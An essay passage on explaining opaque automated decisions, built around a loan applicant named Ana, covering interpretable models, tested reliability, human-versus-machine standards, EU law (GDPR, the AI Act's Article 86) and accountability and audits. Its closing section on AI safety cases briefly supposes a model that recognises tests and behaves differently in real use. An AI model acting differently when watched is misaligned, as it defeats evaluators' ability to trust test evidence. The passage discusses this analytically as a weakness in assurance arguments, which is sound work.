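The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can follow instead of explaining black boxes. If an explanation matched a bank's black box in every case, the bank could use the explanation as its model. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases. If it matches the black box for 90% of applicants, one in ten gets a false account, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is false.

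Rudin thinks that simple models often predict as well as complex ones when the data consist of a table of meaningful facts, although many people assume they predict worse. One of her examples is a model that uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which teams had to explain a black box trained on data about home loans. Rudin's team instead submitted a model that people could follow, and reported that it performed about as well as the black boxes.

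This approach suits loans because the relevant facts are few and most already have names. It is harder to apply to a system that reads X-rays or letters, because its inputs are pixels or words. A readable model can also be unfair, although its readability makes an unfair rule easier to find. The three rules treat men differently from women, and Ana's formula would be just as readable if it deducted points for her postcode.

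Rudin's argument is still a serious problem for step 5. If a bank could have used a readable model that was just as accurate, it chose to make decisions that nobody understands. It can't then cite that lack of understanding as a reason to owe Ana less.

### When tested reliability is enough

Sometimes the opaque system is more accurate. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that using such a system can be right, at least in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know how lithium stabilises mood. They rely on trials that show what happens to patients. London also pointed out that doctors have often trusted a plausible mechanism that turned out to be wrong, so insisting on an explanation can lead to worse care.

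A well-known case from the 1990s shows what the tests have to cover. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. One model produced readable rules, including one that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The rule matched the records because hospitals had given these patients intensive care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it because it had probably learned the same pattern. London could reply that a trial of the network in use would also have revealed the problem, though it might have harmed some patients.

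Banks find it harder than doctors to learn from such tests. A hospital can follow up patients it sends home, but a bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The bank could compare applicants who scored 40 to 49 with those who scored higher only because it used to lend to both groups. If it now refuses everyone who scores below 50, its figures for people like Ana will go out of date, and it will need to make some risky loans to check them.

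Reliability also describes many decisions together, but Ana wants to contest a single one. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) combines arguments about outcomes with arguments about fair procedure. It advises against AI that largely replaces decision-making and leaves people to check the output. It accepts opaque systems in other roles, even in high-risk decisions, if people can still explain what they decided. A bank could let a network flag payslips that look forged and have an employee examine them. The employee can tell Ana that the employer's name is misspelled without knowing why the network flagged the page. If the employee refuses the loan merely because of the flag, the bank again has a decision it cannot explain.

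### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

A loan officer who refused Ana might say her debts worried him. Most people would accept that as an explanation, although neither he nor Ana knows what went on in his brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that we shouldn't normally require more of a machine. They support a right to explanation, but think the explanations should be like those people give one another, which cite a few beliefs and goals and leave out the mechanism. They object to a 2018 report in which a British House of Lords committee considered it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions.

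Zerilli and colleagues offer evidence that people's stated reasons are often a poor guide to their decisions. They quote a researcher who says that human credit checkers are more likely to lend to a well-groomed young person than to a dishevelled one. A judge who has already decided what outcome is fair may search for a precedent to support it, and appeal courts seldom overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the standard of explanation should depend on how much is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. As an exception, they think regulators could probably hold machines to a higher standard if the machines become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

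The evidence about people is persuasive, but it could equally be a reason to ask more of loan officers. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think that opaque algorithms bother us more than human decision-makers do because we wrongly believe we understand how people decide. If so, we tolerate human decision-makers because of a mistake, and that tolerance is a bad standard for anything else.

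The explanations that Zerilli and colleagues recommend for machines also have little to do with beliefs and goals. In one example, a car insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done at most 10% of her driving at night. This counterfactual is useful, but a similar one applies to a thermostat, which would have stayed off if the room had been two degrees warmer. Their practical advice is therefore sound even if nobody ascribes a belief to the insurer's program.

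Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the plane's automatic stability system, which pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers had to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. They could not have learned this from being told that the system believed the nose was too high. Similarly, if the bank's system "believes" that Ana missed a payment, that explains why the bank refused her but not how the error arose. The bank has to discover that its program matches customers by name alone, or it will go on refusing other people for the same reason.

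They add that we can usually examine and change a program's design more easily than a brain, which makes us more responsible for what the program does. They also mention in a note, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy, which machines lack. Because of that right, a bank may not scan its loan officers' brains, though it may inspect every step of its software.

Their other argument concerns what they call proper black boxes. A network that recognises dogs might depend on a combination of pixel values such as

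x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that the intentional stance doesn't apply to such a network and that we have to explain it by its design. Their argument is convincing for the network's inner features, but less so for loans. Ana can understand "you would have got the loan with debts of 5,000 euros" even if the bank's network combines her income and debts in some equally strange way, because the inputs have ordinary meanings. An explanation of that combination would describe the design correctly but wouldn't help her.

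Peters (2022) points out in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people who give a reason for a decision often then try to live up to it. A SHAP list has no such effect on the network it describes, however much anyone can see inside that network. If a loan officer tells Ana that her debts were the problem, he will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant's debts in the same way, and to approve Ana if she comes back without them. His explanation may have been inaccurate when he gave it, but it becomes a better guide to what he will do.

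This is an advantage of human reasons, though an unreliable one, since people sometimes forget what they said or make exceptions. A bank can offer the same advantage, for example by promising Ana a loan if she returns within six months with debts of 5,000 euros and no other change, and keeping that promise even if it has since retrained the network. The explanation then binds the bank, so the network itself doesn't need to be able to keep promises.

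### European law

In the European Union, Ana's rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if, for example, a contract requires it or Ana has consented, but it must then let her ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this included an explanation of her particular case, partly because the regulation mentions such an explanation only in a recital, which isn't binding.

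In February 2025, the EU's highest court decided what a company must explain about an automated decision, in the case of Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month after Dun & Bradstreet assessed her credit automatically. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) mentions that her credit score was good, so telling her the score would only have made the refusal more puzzling. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving her meaningful information, and another court asked the EU court what exactly the company had to do.

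According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. If the company thinks the information includes trade secrets, it must give them to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

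Of the four explanations, the court therefore found the full computation insufficient on its own and favoured something close to a counterfactual. The words "actually applied" also seem to require a faithful explanation, so a bank takes a legal risk if it gives Ana a plausible list of factors without checking it against its system. In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC infers from the judgment that an explanation must be detailed enough for people to exercise their other rights, such as the right to complain. For example, Ana can't complain about a missed payment recorded by mistake if the bank never mentions it.

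Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the same court held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If a loan officer actually weighs the score against other things, Ana may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR, but the EU's AI Act could help her. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the official text of a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes them. To claim it, Ana must consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The industry federation Leaseurope notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

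Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc expects the GDPR to limit the article's effect. It may matter most for decisions that people make with a machine's help, and many banks would describe their decisions that way.

The AI Act's amended timetable also leaves it unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, doesn't list it among the postponed provisions. Under that timetable, Ana has had the right since August 2026. But as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*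 (2026) explains, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that until those rules apply, its system isn't legally high-risk and it owes her nothing under Article 86. Ana could answer that the article refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists.

### Who answers for the decision

Even a good explanation of a machine's decision doesn't establish who should put things right if the decision was wrong. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 worry that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says". Weizenbaum thought this would leave people with no basis for challenging a decision.

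The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argued in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that people always build and operate a system for some purpose, and that somebody decides it is fit for that purpose. People can examine its design and goals, and compare its inputs with its results, even if they can't follow its mechanism. When outsiders find a system inscrutable, it is often because its owner has the power to keep them out. Kroll concluded that policymakers shouldn't accept inscrutability as an excuse, and should demand good engineering and evidence that the system works.

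Kroll is persuasive about responsibility. In many countries, a dog's keeper has to pay for injuries it causes, even though nobody expects the keeper to explain or predict its behaviour in detail. On the same principle, a legislature could make the bank compensate Ana for a wrongful refusal, which would also give the bank a reason to find out how its system fails. Kroll's argument shows less about explanation, because a bank can have good evidence that its network is suitable for lending decisions and still not know why the network rejected her application.

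Auditors can collect some of that evidence without understanding the network. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish regular independent reviews of how well a system does its work from checks that it has suitable credentials, such as a certificate issued before purchase. They would use the reviews, which are stricter, where more is at stake. An auditor might submit 1,000 real applications to a bank's system twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and count how many decisions change.

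Ana's formula would pass that test because it doesn't include sex. But if women who apply have spent, on average, one year less in their current job than men, they will lose five points on average. The auditor therefore has to compare the results for women and men and check whether any difference reflects a real difference in repayment. Someone then has to decide whether the bank may use a fact that predicts repayment but disadvantages women, because testing the system cannot settle that question.

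Developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to make similar arguments, called safety cases, about whole models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might claim that a model can't cause a certain harm because it lacks the ability, or because other software would stop it.

A safety case shows what its authors are relying on, so critics can attack a particular step. Any step that depends on how the model will behave still requires an understanding of the model. For example, if the evidence comes from tests that the model could recognise as tests, the case needs further reason to believe that the model will behave the same way in use. A step that relies on a limit outside the model, such as a bank account without an overdraft, is easier to defend.

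Companies that write their own safety cases have an interest in concluding that their systems are safe. Outside auditors can help correct for this, but how much they help depends largely on whether they can run their own tests on the model or only read what the company gives them.

An auditor of either kind of system looks for faults that affect many people. The bank's system could pass every audit even if one of Ana's four facts belonged to somebody else, so she would still need to see those facts and be able to reach an employee authorized to correct them.
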